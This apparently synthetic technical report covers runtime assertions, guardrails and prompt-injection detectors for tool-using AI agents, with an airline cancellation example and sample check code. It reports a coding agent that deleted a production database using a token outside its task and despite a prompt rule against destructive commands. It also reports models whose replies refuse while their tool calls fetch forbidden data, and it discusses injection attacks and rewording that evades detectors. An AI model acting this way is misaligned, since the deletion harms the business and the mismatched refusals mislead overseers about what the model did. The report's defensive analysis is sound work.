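# Runtime assertions for AI agents and how they complement input and output guardrails

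## What a runtime assertion is and where it acts in an agent's run

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. The model produces only text, so to act it writes a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and arguments. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the loop and executes these calls.

A runtime assertion is a condition that software checks while the agent is working, with a defined response if the condition fails. The condition can concern a proposed action, the state (facts outside the model that tools read and change, such as database records) or the trace (the ordered record of a run's messages, tool calls and results). For example, an airline's customer-service agent may cancel a reservation only if the database shows that the reservation is eligible for cancellation.

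Developers could also put the same rule in the model's instructions, and often they put it nowhere else. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent systems where a program calls a language model and acts on the reply. It ranks constraints by how strongly the program enforces them. The weakest is a prompt-only constraint, which only asks the model to comply and fails whenever the model errs or someone slips it contrary instructions. A code-checked constraint fails only if the check has a bug. A capability-bound constraint does not fail, because the model never has the tool it would need to break it. Of the constraints that developers had placed in prompts, 67% were prompt-only. Writing a runtime assertion turns a prompt-only constraint into a code-checked one.

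Input and output guardrails are filters or classifiers that screen the text a model receives and the text it produces. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) cites Llama Guard, a model that classifies inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe, and NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for programming rules about conversations. It adds that agents with tools also need checks on tool arguments, execution state and downstream effects.

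### One run of the airline agent

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a test suite in which agents serve simulated customers, includes a short exchange with an airline agent. A customer with reservation JK9O19 wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. The agent's instructions contain the airline's policy, which forbids changing basic economy tickets or cancelling them more than 24 hours after booking. The time is 15:00 on 15 May 2024. The model calls a lookup tool, which returns a record of a basic economy reservation created at 18:00 the day before. The agent tells the customer that it cannot change the ticket but can cancel it and book another. The customer chooses only to cancel. The model then calls `cancel_reservation` with the reservation number, and the tool writes "cancelled" into the record and returns the updated record to the model.

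The ticket was 21 hours old, so the cancellation was legitimate. If the customer had written at 19:00, the policy would have forbidden it, even though the request and the tool call would have been identical. Telling the two cases apart requires the creation time in the database and the current time, and neither appears in the call.

The tool may well carry out the forbidden call. Yao and colleagues note that their tools enforce some restrictions (an unknown payment method produces an error) and leave others to the agent, such as how many bags the customer must pay for. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes a cancellation tool that checks whether the reservation exists and then sets its status to cancelled, regardless of the policy's fare rules. The paper calls such tools policy-permissive. With an agent built on the small model gpt-4o-mini, 78% of the failures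 observed in the airline setting left the database wrong without any tool raising an error, so an operator reading the transcript would have thought the task was completed correctly.

The table follows the cancellation through the loop and marks where each kind of check can act.

| Step | What happens | Check that can act |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer's message enters the model's context | Input guardrail |
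| Model output | The model writes a tool call instead of a reply | Output guardrail, if the operator screens every output and not only replies |
| Tool call | The harness receives `cancel_reservation` for JK9O19 and has not yet run it | Runtime assertion on the action, the state and the trace |
| State change | The tool sets the record's status to cancelled | Whatever checks the tool contains |
| Result | The tool returns the updated record | Runtime assertion on the new state; input guardrail on the returned text |
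| Reply | The agent tells the customer that the reservation is cancelled | Output guardrail |

Input guardrails appear twice because tool results also enter the model as text. A result can carry a prompt injection, which is text written to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. In the 19:00 version of the run, however, nobody is attacking and every message is harmless, so even a perfect classifier of harmful text would have nothing to flag. The check that matters runs between the third and fourth rows, when the harness has a concrete proposal and the database is still intact.

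### From a rule to an invariant

A precondition must be true before an action, a postcondition must be true after it, and an invariant must be true at every step of a run. The rule "Cancel only if eligible" looks like a precondition of one tool, but it also applies to the whole run.

To see this, number the steps of a run 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let a_t be the action the agent proposes at step t, and s_t the state just before that action, including the current time. Let eligible(r, s) be true when reservation r qualifies for cancellation in state s. The rule then becomes:

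for every step t and every reservation r: if a_t = cancel(r), then eligible(r, s_t).

At the lookup step the action is not a cancellation, so the "if" part is false and the condition holds trivially. At the cancellation step the harness must evaluate eligible(JK9O19, s_t), which is true at 15:00 and false at 19:00. A single false step violates the invariant for the entire run, whatever the agent does afterwards.

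The invariant covers the whole run, but the harness can maintain it without looking ahead. If software checks the precondition at each proposed cancellation and refuses every call that fails it, then every cancellation that happens was eligible, however long the run lasts and however erratic the model is. This guarantee depends on all cancellations passing through the check and on the relevant facts not changing between the check and the write.

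Reddy and colleagues implement the rule this way, as a function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the database state and returns "allow" or "reject". The function doesn't write any data or call a model. In their version, eligibility depends on fare class, timing, insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip.

Postconditions are checked after a tool call. After cancel(r), the status of r should be "cancelled" and every other reservation should be unchanged. A failure points to a broken tool or an incomplete write, and the agent may have done nothing wrong. The check runs too late to prevent the change, so the system has to repair the state or raise an alarm.

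Some rules cannot be checked from a call's arguments and the current state alone. *Soteria* (2026), a system that combines verified planning with enforcement during the run, gives the example that an agent may cancel a reservation only after looking it up. The database may not record lookups, so checking this rule requires the trace. *Soteria* therefore gives each tool a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its inputs and outputs, and separately uses formulas in first-order logic to define which traces are safe. An execution conforms if its trace satisfies all the formulas and every call satisfies its tool's precondition. The definition omits postconditions, presumably because they describe what the tool delivers rather than what the agent may request.

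### Recording, intervening, and checking afterwards

When an assertion fails, the software can record the failure and let the run continue (monitoring), or it can intervene (enforcement). In the 19:00 run, monitoring would only log the wrongful cancellation of the airline reservation, while enforcement would prevent it. After blocking a call, the system that Reddy and colleagues built gives the model a structured reason for the rejection instead of the tool's result, so the model can revise its plan.

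Barke and Murali (2026) give a retail example of this in *Agents as Software*. An agent looks up order 4821, checks the return policy and then tries to issue a refund of 127. The software keeps a compact list of facts established so far, including that the customer has not yet shipped the item back. The shop must receive the item before a refund can be issued, so the software blocks the call, and the agent then asks for confirmation of the return. Barke and Murali call this component a runtime monitor, as much of the literature does. Because it blocks a call, it counts as enforcement under the distinction drawn here.

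Monitoring is still useful because a new assertion may be wrong, and a wrong assertion that blocks calls will refuse customers what they were entitled to. Having it only record violations at first exposes such mistakes with little harm. Real violations will go through in the meantime, which may be tolerable for a baggage fee but is much less so for a payment to a stranger.

Assertions can also be checked offline, on the logs of a finished run. Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues (2026) do this with a temporal logic on tool-call traces in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, whose subtitle calls it an offline study. Offline checking lets a developer try many candidate rules on the same traces without endangering anyone. It cannot stop a violation, though, and it cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal, because the recorded run contains none.

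Benchmarks also check runs afterwards, to grade them, and two of them supply much of the evidence on runtime assertions. τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, has agents serve simulated customers in retail, airline and telecom settings. Its airline setting has 50 tasks and a mock database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives agents 97 tasks in office work, Slack, travel and banking. It combines these with attackers' goals to create 629 security cases in which tool results contain prompt injections.

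τ²-bench uses "assertion functions" in its telecom tasks to check the final state, for instance whether the customer's phone service is connected. These differ from runtime assertions because they grade a run after it finishes and cannot affect it while it is in progress. Grading by final state can also miss policy violations. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that in the original τ-bench, an agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation violates the policy but can still earn full marks because the database ends up as expected. Detecting that violation requires a condition on the trace.

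Results on the airline tasks also need care because scores from before and after corrections to the tasks are not comparable. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline set lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, such as incorrect answer keys and contradictions in the policy. Reddy and colleagues used a corrected set, and Barres lists further community fixes in τ³-bench, released in March 2026.

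### Where the idea comes from

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan et al., 2020) traces the use of assertions in programming to work by Goldstine and others in 1947 and by Alan Turing in 1949. In 1969, Tony Hoare introduced a formal logic for reasoning about programs with assertions. In modern notation, {P} C {Q} means that if the precondition P is true before command C runs, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q is true afterwards. Enough of these statements, called Hoare triples, can be combined to prove a program correct without running it. Bertrand Meyer later developed the idea into a method of building software called design by contract, in which the caller of a routine must meet its precondition and the routine must then meet its postcondition.

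Both traditions assume that a program's text determines its behaviour. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, which adapts Meyer's contracts to company agents, says this assumption fails because identical inputs to an agent need not produce identical outputs. Weng and colleagues conclude that if C in the triple is a call to a language model, no proof can establish Q, and Q holds only where the surrounding program checks it.

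Runtime verification, a branch of formal methods, already works this way. It checks the current execution, step by step, against a formal property instead of trying to prove something about all possible executions. Barke and Murali recommend adapting this approach to agents, with reservations. Conventional verification assumes that the basic conditions have definite answers. For an agent, some of them are semantic predicates, such as whether food is rotten, which depend on meaning and need a fallible judge. An agent can also rewrite its own plans, memory or code while it runs, so what is being checked may not stay fixed.

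Kang and colleagues applied assertions to machine learning before today's AI agents existed. They define a model assertion as any function of a model's inputs and outputs that returns a yes or no, or a severity score, to indicate that an error may be occurring. One example flags a car that a vision system detects in one video frame, misses in the next and detects again in the third. Another counts the objects on which a self-driving car's camera and laser sensor disagree. The assertions they tested took at most 60 lines of code each and were right in 88 to 100% of the cases they flagged. They also caught errors that the model had made with high confidence, which methods based on the model's own uncertainty would miss. Developers could use a failed assertion to write a log entry, trigger a correction such as shutting down an autopilot, or select data for further training.

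These assertions flag probable mistakes in predictions. A car that vanishes for one frame is almost certainly a detection error, but it doesn't break a rule. The airline's condition encodes a rule, so any cancellation that fails it is a violation, provided that the code matches the policy.

*DSPy Assertions* (2023) brought runtime assertions to language models. DSPy is a framework for writing programs that combine several language-model calls, and its assertions let a developer attach computable constraints to any step. When a constraint fails, the program backtracks and the model tries again. The developer can also use the constraints when compiling the program, to obtain prompts and examples that lead to fewer failures. *DSPy Assertions* reports substantial gains on four case studies. Retrying works for drafts because a rejected draft has changed nothing in the world, so producing another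 takes only time and computation. An agent's tool call can have effects that a retry doesn't undo, such as cancelling a reservation, so work on agents has moved the check to just before the tool runs.

AgentSpec expresses constraints on agent actions as rules, each with a trigger and conditions that can block an unsafe action before it executes. According to *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026), ContractSkill checks a precondition before each step and a postcondition after it, and if a check fails, it constructs a counterexample that identifies the faulty state change. Agent Behavioral Contracts, by Bhardwaj, adds invariants and recovery procedures to the preconditions, and requires probabilistic rather than strict satisfaction. *Soteria* and the work of Reddy and colleagues take a similar approach, with *Soteria* using formal logic and Reddy and colleagues using small Python functions.

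Weng and colleagues found that 82% of call sites in the systems they studied had some check both before and after the model call, but only 5.3% met every constraint that the site's job required. Language-model agents derived the required constraints without access to the code, and human reviewers checked the steps. The exact percentage therefore deserves some caution, but the gap is too wide for errors in the constraints to explain it. The team also tested 60 of the underlying weaknesses at runtime and triggered 38. Enforcing the missing constraint in code stopped all 38.

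### One thing under several names

Authors have no standard term for these checks. Reddy and colleagues use "gate" only for deterministic functions that call no model. *StepGuard* (2026) uses "guard" for a trained model that judges each step before tool execution, and this model can be wrong in a way that a date comparison cannot. Song and *Soteria* use "contract". *Agentao* (2026) describes a "policy-governed" harness, which decides whether a tool action is authorised and bounded. The term "shield", from reinforcement learning, also appears.

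In the rest of this report, "runtime assertion" covers all of these, whether ordinary code or a model evaluates the condition. "Guardrail" means only a check on text entering or leaving the model, and "policy" means the airline's written rules, not the code that enforces them.

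## What input and output guardrails catch and what they miss

The simplest guardrail is a pattern filter. It searches every message for text patterns that a developer has listed, such as the format of a payment card number or a dangerous shell command. The search is fast and gives the same answer every time. But Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, points out that trivial rewriting can hide a dangerous shell command from a filter that lists only its usual form. Yang's system rewrites commands into plainer variants and checks all of them against its patterns. It judged about 93% of disguised commands correctly, although Yang had already patched the rules and does not present the scenarios as an unseen test.

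A content classifier learns what to flag from labelled examples. Llama Guard is a small language model fine-tuned to recognise a list of hazard categories. Prompt-injection detectors often have a different design. The ten that Mozilla.ai tested for *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* are all encoder-only models, which can label text but not generate it. A model that generates text can end up following instructions in the text it inspects, which Mozilla.ai thinks is probably why developers chose encoders.

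A developer can also use a general language model as a judge by putting the criterion in its prompt. In the preprint *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) showed such judges a proposed action and asked how likely it was to violate a safety, security, privacy, authorisation or financial-control policy, as a whole number from 0 to 100. Dividing the answer by 100 gives a risk score s(x) for the text x. The software blocks the action if s(x) ≥ θ, where θ is a threshold the operator chooses.

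A check of this kind makes two sorts of error, a miss and a false block, with these rates:

miss rate β = P(s(x) < θ, given that x is a violation)

false-block rate α = P(s(x) ≥ θ, given that x is compliant)

Raising the threshold θ lets more actions through, so the guardrail blocks fewer safe actions (α falls) but misses more unsafe ones (β rises). Llama Guard returns only "safe" or "unsafe", so in Ray's tests it has no threshold to adjust and a single pair of error rates.

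### Judging meaning

Some rules need such a judge. Ray's example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money. It must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list, never transfer more than a set amount to one recipient in a day, and send nothing once the user has revoked its access. Ordinary code can enforce the transfer limit with a running total and the revocation with a yes-or-no flag. It can also check an email's recipient against the approved list, but something must first decide whether the body contains personal data. A pattern can catch a passport number but will miss a sentence that says which passenger is travelling for cancer treatment.

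On a small, hand-picked set of actions, a 7-billion-parameter judge separated emails that broke this rule from permitted ones with an AUC of 0.98, meaning a randomly chosen violation would score higher than a randomly chosen permitted email about 98% of the time.

The airline's reservations database doesn't record whether a customer is threatening the staff, whether the agent's reply is polite, or whether a note in a booking is meant for the check-in desk or is an attempt to give the agent orders. An assertion that depends on any of these has to call a classifier or a judge.

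Even simple pattern matching is useful where personal data has a known format. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) planted such data in the results of mock tools. They ran six models with and without software that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed matching data from the results. The software reduced leaks in all six models' replies, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from removing data and how much from blocking calls.

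Mozilla.ai compared ten detectors of hostile text. It tested them on 11,250 attacks in emails and 22,550 in tables, all from BIPIA, a collection of injection attacks hidden in ordinary formats. It also included 11,248 harmless prompts from another dataset. The table shows five of the detectors. Precision is the share of flagged texts that were attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that the detector flagged.

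| Detector | Precision and recall, emails | Precision and recall, tables | Harmless prompts flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.79 and 0.96 | 0.88 and 0.94 | about 26% |
| Deepset | 0.64 and 1.00 | 0.78 and 1.00 | about 56% |
| Sentinel | 0.93 and 0.82 | 0.35 and 0.02 | about 6% |
| Harm Guard | 0.98 and 0.46 | 0.96 and 0.09 | about 1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.70 and 0.58 | 0.25 and 0.04 | about 25% |

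The last column is calculated from the other figures. PIGuard caught 96% of 11,250 email attacks, or 10,800. With a precision of 0.79, it must also have flagged about 2,870 of the 11,248 harmless prompts. PIGuard was the only detector that did well on both formats, and Mozilla.ai calls it effective, but an operator who blocked everything it flagged would block a quarter of harmless prompts like these. The precision figures look better than that because attacks made up half of the email test and two thirds of the table test, where a detector that flagged every text would have had a precision of 0.67.

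Sentinel's recall fell from 0.82 on emails to 0.02 on tables, so a good result in one format is weak evidence of a good result in another. An airline agent reads database records, which resemble the tables more than the emails. But the harmless texts in the test were prompts, so it does not measure how often these detectors would flag an ordinary record. The results are also undated and predate a second version of Sentinel.

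### Facts that are not in the text

In the airline example, a guardrail that reads the customer's message and the tool call receives the same text for the permitted cancellation at 15:00 and the forbidden one at 19:00. If it blocks that text with probability q, it wrongly blocks the permitted cancellation with probability α = q and misses the forbidden one with probability β = 1 − q. These error rates sum to 1 for any q, so the guardrail is no better than a coin toss at telling the two cancellations apart.

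An operator could also give the guardrail the reservation record and the current time. But the guardrail is a trained model, so it would estimate the difference between two timestamps, which code can calculate exactly.

Mozilla.ai's second experiment suggests that off-the-shelf judge models are poor at checking tool calls. The experiment used 13,054 tool calls from the HammerBench dataset, each with the user's request, the available tools and a label for whether the call was correct. Two judge models, FlowJudge and GLIDER, were asked to judge whether the chosen tool existed and whether the call had enough parameters and was relevant to the request. GLIDER had a precision of 0.45 and a recall of 0.32, while FlowJudge had a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.04.

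With three worked examples in its prompt, FlowJudge improved to a precision of about 0.6 and a recall of about 0.5, but its verdicts changed from one run to the next. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.26 or 0.27 between runs. FlowJudge scored one correct call, a lookup of a speeding record, as 1, then 2, then 1, where 2 is the maximum. In the first run, it listed all three criteria as met but still lowered the score for missing details.

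As Mozilla.ai stresses, neither model was built to judge function calls, so the result does not show that judges are unreliable in general. It does show a drawback of using a judge where code would do. Of the three criteria, only relevance depends on meaning, so a program can settle the other two with certainty by looking up the tool's name and required parameters in the tool list.

Whether an action breaks a rule can depend on past actions as much as on present records. Suppose Ray's assistant may transfer at most 1,000 a day to any one recipient, and it makes three transfers of 400 to the same person in one day. The third breaks the rule, but a guardrail that examines one message at a time misses it because each transfer is an ordinary payment on its own. An attacker can use the same weakness by spreading a theft over steps that each look routine.

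### A refusal in the reply and a forbidden call

An operator who screens only an agent's replies assumes that a safe reply comes with a safe action. Cartagena and Teixeira tested whether that holds when the model itself refuses a request. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, mock tools in six regulated fields, such as pharmaceuticals and finance. Most of the requests sought forbidden data, and many of these used jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. Ordinary code scored each of the 17,420 runs on whether the model attempted a forbidden tool call and, separately, on whether its final message refused the request without revealing personal data.

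In one pharmaceutical case, the model said it had to follow data protection protocols, but it also called the tools that query and export the protected data. All six models produced cases like this. There were still 219 such cases when Cartagena and Teixeira used a system prompt that told the model to verify authorisation before every tool call and to explain a refusal instead of proceeding.

The experiment scored the last message of each run, which comes after the tool calls. In some runs, the agent may therefore have changed its mind after making a call, and where software blocked the call, the refusal may only report the block. Either way, a guardrail on replies would let the refusal through, whatever the agent had done beforehand. This is an inference, since the experiment did not test any guardrail classifier.

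*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports the same divergence on 2,304 prompts. A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls, and in some cases the gap reached 66% of the requests the model had refused in chat. In four of the five models examined internally, the signal behind chat refusals was weaker when the model was selecting an action, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, so its loss cannot be the whole explanation.

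### Damage without an attacker

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms and other rental businesses. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* relays founder Jer Crane's account. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web domains and did not know it could also be used to delete volumes. Railway's interface required no confirmation, the deletion took nine seconds, and the backups disappeared too because Railway kept them in the same volume.

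Railway's founder, Jake Cooper, confirmed the central facts in a statement to ABC News. A customer's agent with a fully permissioned token had called an old endpoint that lacked Railway's delay on deletions. Railway restored the data from its backups and added the delay to that endpoint.

Nobody attacked PocketOS, so an injection detector would have had nothing to find. A request to delete a storage volume isn't offensive either, and it may be sensible in a test environment. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging (test) environment, and it quoted a standing instruction not to run destructive commands the user hadn't requested. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such a confession is generated text and doesn't show that the system understood what it did. If the quotation is accurate, though, the rule existed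 only in the prompt and didn't prevent the deletion.

A check on the call could have stopped the deletion regardless of why the model proposed it. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as an approval by text message. A token restricted to web domains would have prevented the deletion.

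One case is not enough to tell how common such accidents are. Yang claims that accidental harm is the most frequent kind of agent incident, ahead of jailbreaks, but cites two benchmarks for this, not records of incidents.

### Misses and false blocks

In Ray's tests, Llama-Guard-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, flagged 85% of the violations in a set of 60 hand-picked tool calls and wrongly blocked 9% of the compliant actions. On texts from AgentDojo, it flagged only 54% of the injections, with a false-block rate of 10%. Ray attributes the misses to the use of harmful-content categories, which cover only part of what counts as a violation for an agent. An instruction to transfer money, for example, is not harmful content.

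The AgentDojo figures come from 97 user tasks and 35 injection goals, all given to the classifier as plain instructions without the surrounding run, so they are not error rates for live tool calls. With only 35 injections, sampling error alone gives the 54% figure a 95% interval of roughly 38% to 70%. The figures also don't account for attackers who adapt their text to the classifier, which can raise the miss rate above the tested one. In Ray's tests, even one fixed change of wording raised the miss rate for 8 of 11 judges.

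When violations are rare, error rates like these make most alarms false. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are violations. At the AgentDojo rates, the guardrail catches about 5 of the 10 but also blocks 10% of the 9,990 compliant actions, or about 1,000. Roughly one alarm in 190 is a real violation. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-block rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.05%.

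False blocks also accumulate over a run. If a harmless run contains 20 tool calls and each has a 10% chance of a false block, then with independent errors the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

If a classifier wrongly blocks 10% of harmless calls and its errors are independent, it would interrupt about 88% of harmless 20-call runs. Errors are probably not independent, since a phrase that triggers the classifier once may recur throughout the run. In the extreme case, where all 20 checks give the same result, it would interrupt 10% of harmless runs. With independent errors, keeping interruptions below 5% of harmless runs would require a false-block rate of about 0.26% per call.

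Ray proves a limit on how much improving the check can help. Let I be the information the check can read before the action runs, and let roc_I(β) be the lowest false-block rate that any rule using only I, including a randomized one, can achieve while missing at most a share β of violations. No threshold, vote or wrapper that uses the same information can get below roc_I(β) without missing more than that share.

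The proof relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. For each possible text x, compare how often it occurs among violations and among compliant actions:

L(x) = P(x, given a violation) / P(x, given a compliant action).

The best rule blocks the texts with the highest ratios L(x). If a rule blocks a text with a low ratio and allows one with a high ratio, swapping them catches more violations for the same number of false blocks. Once no such swap remains, reducing one kind of error means accepting more of the other. In the extreme case of the two airline cancellations, the texts are identical, so L(x) = 1 and no rule that reads only those texts can do better than chance.

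The limit on the trade-off depends on what I includes. If I is only Llama Guard's verdict, no processing of that verdict can improve the trade-off. Adding a second judge that reads the same text can help, because it may notice something that Llama Guard missed. Ray averaged the scores of three judges and obtained an AUC of 0.839, against 0.814 for the best of the three, but did not test whether the difference exceeded chance. However many judges read the text, they cannot exceed the limit set by the information in it. Raising that limit requires new information, such as a database record or the source of an instruction.

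Ray's experiment with 123 tool calls from AgentDojo shows how much the source of an instruction can matter. Each call appeared in two identically worded versions, one prompted by an instruction from the user and the other by an instruction in a tool's output, which has no authority to give orders. A judge that saw only the call could rank the unauthorised version as riskier no more than 50% of the time, counting ties as half. When judges also saw the source, a model with 7 billion parameters reached 97%, but one with 3 billion reached only 56% and one with half a billion stayed at 50%.

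An operator can instead choose a stricter threshold and accept the false blocks. Ray did this by calibrating θ on labelled violations to keep the expected share of misses below a target. At a target of 5%, all 23 judges blocked everything, because half of the 35 injections were kept for testing and the other half were too few to support any milder threshold. At a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations and blocked 78% of compliant actions. A larger sample of violations would permit a milder threshold, but most operators will have few real violations to calibrate on.

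The limit holds only if blocking an action does not change what the agent proposes next, and in a real run it often does. Ray therefore had judges screen the calls of a live agent under attack, with 949 runs in each condition. A 3-billion-parameter judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of proposed calls, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. It blocked 85% of calls in the office-work setting, where no attack had succeeded even without the judge. A 7-billion-parameter judge with a higher threshold blocked only 12% of calls overall, but 30 attacks still succeeded, a reduction from 45 that could be due to chance.

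In a further comparison of 389 matched pairs of runs, the smaller judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present. Ray attributes those 5 to a blocked action sending the agent down a different path, which led to another attack. Error rates measured on a fixed set of texts cannot capture this effect, so an operator has to run the agent with the guardrail on to find out what it prevents and what problems it causes.

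## Turning a written policy into assertions about single actions

A check can distinguish the airline's permitted cancellation from the forbidden one by reading the reservation record and the clock. Someone first has to turn the policy into conditions that code can evaluate. A developer can do this in six steps: listing the tools and what they change, finding the rules that apply to each change, determining whether the call's arguments and the current state are enough to decide each rule, naming a trusted source for every fact, writing the condition as code, and having another person review it.

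### From tools to rules to facts

The airline agent in τ²-bench has 14 tools, six of which write to the database. Those six should get assertions first, because a wrong call to one of them leaves an error in the database. The other tools may need assertions too if they return confidential data.

The developer then collects the policy's restrictions on each tool. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) quotes the sentences from an airline policy that its software converted into rules. The table sorts these sentences by tool.

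| Tool | Restrictions in the policy | Facts the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| `cancel_reservation` | The customer has not flown any part of the trip, and one of four grounds for cancelling applies | Reservation record, flight status, current time and, for one ground, the customer's reason |
| `update_reservation_flights` | Basic economy flights stay as booked; the cabin stays the same once the customer has flown part of the trip; the payment method is already in the customer's profile | Reservation record, proposed flights and cabin, flight status, customer profile |
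| `update_reservation_baggages` | The customer may add bags but not remove them | Old and new number of bags |
| `update_reservation_passengers` | The number of passengers stays the same | Old and new passenger lists |
| `book_reservation` | At most five passengers; at most one certificate, one credit card and three gift cards; the payment method is already in the profile | The call's arguments, customer profile |
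| All six, including `send_certificate` | The customer has explicitly confirmed the details | The conversation |

Going through the tools one at a time makes gaps visible. Here, only the general confirmation rule restricts `send_certificate`, so a developer would notice that certificates have no limit. Such a limit would belong in the policy's clause on who is eligible for compensation. In one experiment, NOMOS discarded the rule drafted from that clause because the draft covered every tool instead of naming particular ones. Reading the policy sentence by sentence afterwards also helps catch rules that didn't seem to belong to any tool.

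The third step is to ask what each rule depends on. Reddy and colleagues call a rule state-decidable if code can compute the answer from the call's arguments and the current state. The passenger rule qualifies because code only has to compare the lengths of two lists. The confirmation rule does not, because a check has to look for the customer's "yes" in the conversation history of the run. Rules that require legal interpretation or human judgement don't qualify either.

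Some rules could be checked from the database and the tool call if not for one missing fact. Travel insurance is a ground for cancelling only if it covers the customer's reason, and the tool call doesn't include the reason. The developer could have the customer choose a reason on a form and store the answer in the database, or could send these cases to an employee. A simpler option is to allow cancellation of every insured booking and trust the model to judge the reason, but then only the prompt enforces that part of the rule. Yu and colleagues wrote 16 airline rules by hand as a reference, and these do not cover the reason. They discovered the omission when a judge model with the full policy flagged cancellations that the rules had allowed.

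Next, each fact should come from a source other than the word of the person making the request. The booking time should come from the reservation record and the current time from the system clock. In one τ²-bench task, the customer gives a false account of the booking to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues report that agents built on gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1 solved this task in all 16 runs with checks that read the database, and at most once in 16 without them. A better prompt would probably not have helped, since the model was wrong about the facts and may have known the rule.

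NOMOS takes facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, not from the model's own statements. If an injected instruction causes the model to write that the customer has approved a transfer, the software does not record an approval.

### The cancellation check

Under the policy, if the customer has flown any part of the trip, the agent must transfer the case to a person. Otherwise, the agent may cancel if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline has cancelled the flight, the booking is in business class, or insurance covers the reason.

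Written as a function that allows or rejects the proposed call, the check looks like this in code close to Python:

```
def check(tool, args, state):
    if tool != "cancel_reservation":
        return ALLOW
    r = state.reservations.get(args["reservation_id"])
    if r is None:
        return REJECT("no such reservation")
    if any(state.flown(f) for f in r.flights):
        return REJECT("customer has flown part of the trip")
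    grounds = [
        state.now - r.created_at <= 24 * HOUR,
        any(state.airline_cancelled(f) for f in r.flights),
        r.cabin == "business",
        r.insured and r.stated_reason in COVERED_REASONS,
    ]
    if any(grounds):
        return ALLOW
    return REJECT("no ground for cancellation")
```

The developer would have to add the field `stated_reason`, for example from the form described above. Everything else comes from the reservation record, the flight data and the clock.

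The next table shows the function's results for reservation JK9O19 at the two times used earlier, and for an invented business-class booking whose outbound flight has already taken place. These results hold if JK9O19 has no insurance and the airline has cancelled none of the flights.

| Condition | JK9O19 at 15:00 | JK9O19 at 19:00 | Business booking, outbound flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer has flown part of the trip | No | No | Yes |
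| Booked within 24 hours | Yes (21 hours) | No (25 hours) | No |
| Airline cancelled a flight | No | No | No |
| Business class | No | No | Yes |
| Insurance covers the reason | No | No | No |
| Result | Allow | Reject | Reject |

The business booking shows why the order of the tests matters. If the function checked the grounds first and returned "allow" as soon as it found one, it would accept business class and never check for the flown segment.

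The code also settles questions that the policy leaves open. It counts a booking that is exactly 24 hours old as eligible, and it lets one flight cancelled by the airline justify cancelling the whole reservation. Its last line makes a larger assumption, that the agent must refuse to cancel in all other cases. The quoted clause only lists cases in which the agent can cancel. Yu and colleagues call this step the contrapositive, but it is the inverse, which does not follow logically from the original sentence. The airline almost certainly intends "if" to mean "only if", but a reviewer should confirm this interpretation.

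The matching postcondition compares the database before and after the call:

```
def confirm(args, before, after):
    rid = args["reservation_id"]
    return (after.reservations[rid].status == "cancelled"
            and changed(before, after) == {rid})
```

Here `changed` returns the set of reservations whose records differ. It should reread the database rather than rely on the tool's reply, because a faulty tool could report a cancellation it never saved. On a live system, other customers' bookings change at the same time, so `changed` would have to cover only the records this call wrote, which a database's transaction log can supply.

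A postcondition cannot replace the precondition. In the 19:00 run, the policy forbids the cancellation, but `confirm` still returns true because the tool cancels exactly the reservation it received.

### Rules that need no assertion

Some tools already enforce the rule that an assertion would check. In τ²-bench's retail setting, the tool that cancels an order first checks that the order is pending and that the reason is valid. A forbidden call raises an error and changes nothing, so the agent can immediately try something else. An assertion here would repeat the tool's own check. The airline setting's cancellation tool is permissive and raises no such error, so an assertion there prevents forbidden cancellations that would otherwise go through silently.

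Repeating the test can do harm. Reddy and colleagues added checks to eight retail tasks, and successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64. A drop that small could be chance, but they attribute most of it to a bug in their code, which blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. In another comparison, on 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a check for elements missing from the tool schema never fired. Most bad calls in those tasks already produced an error.

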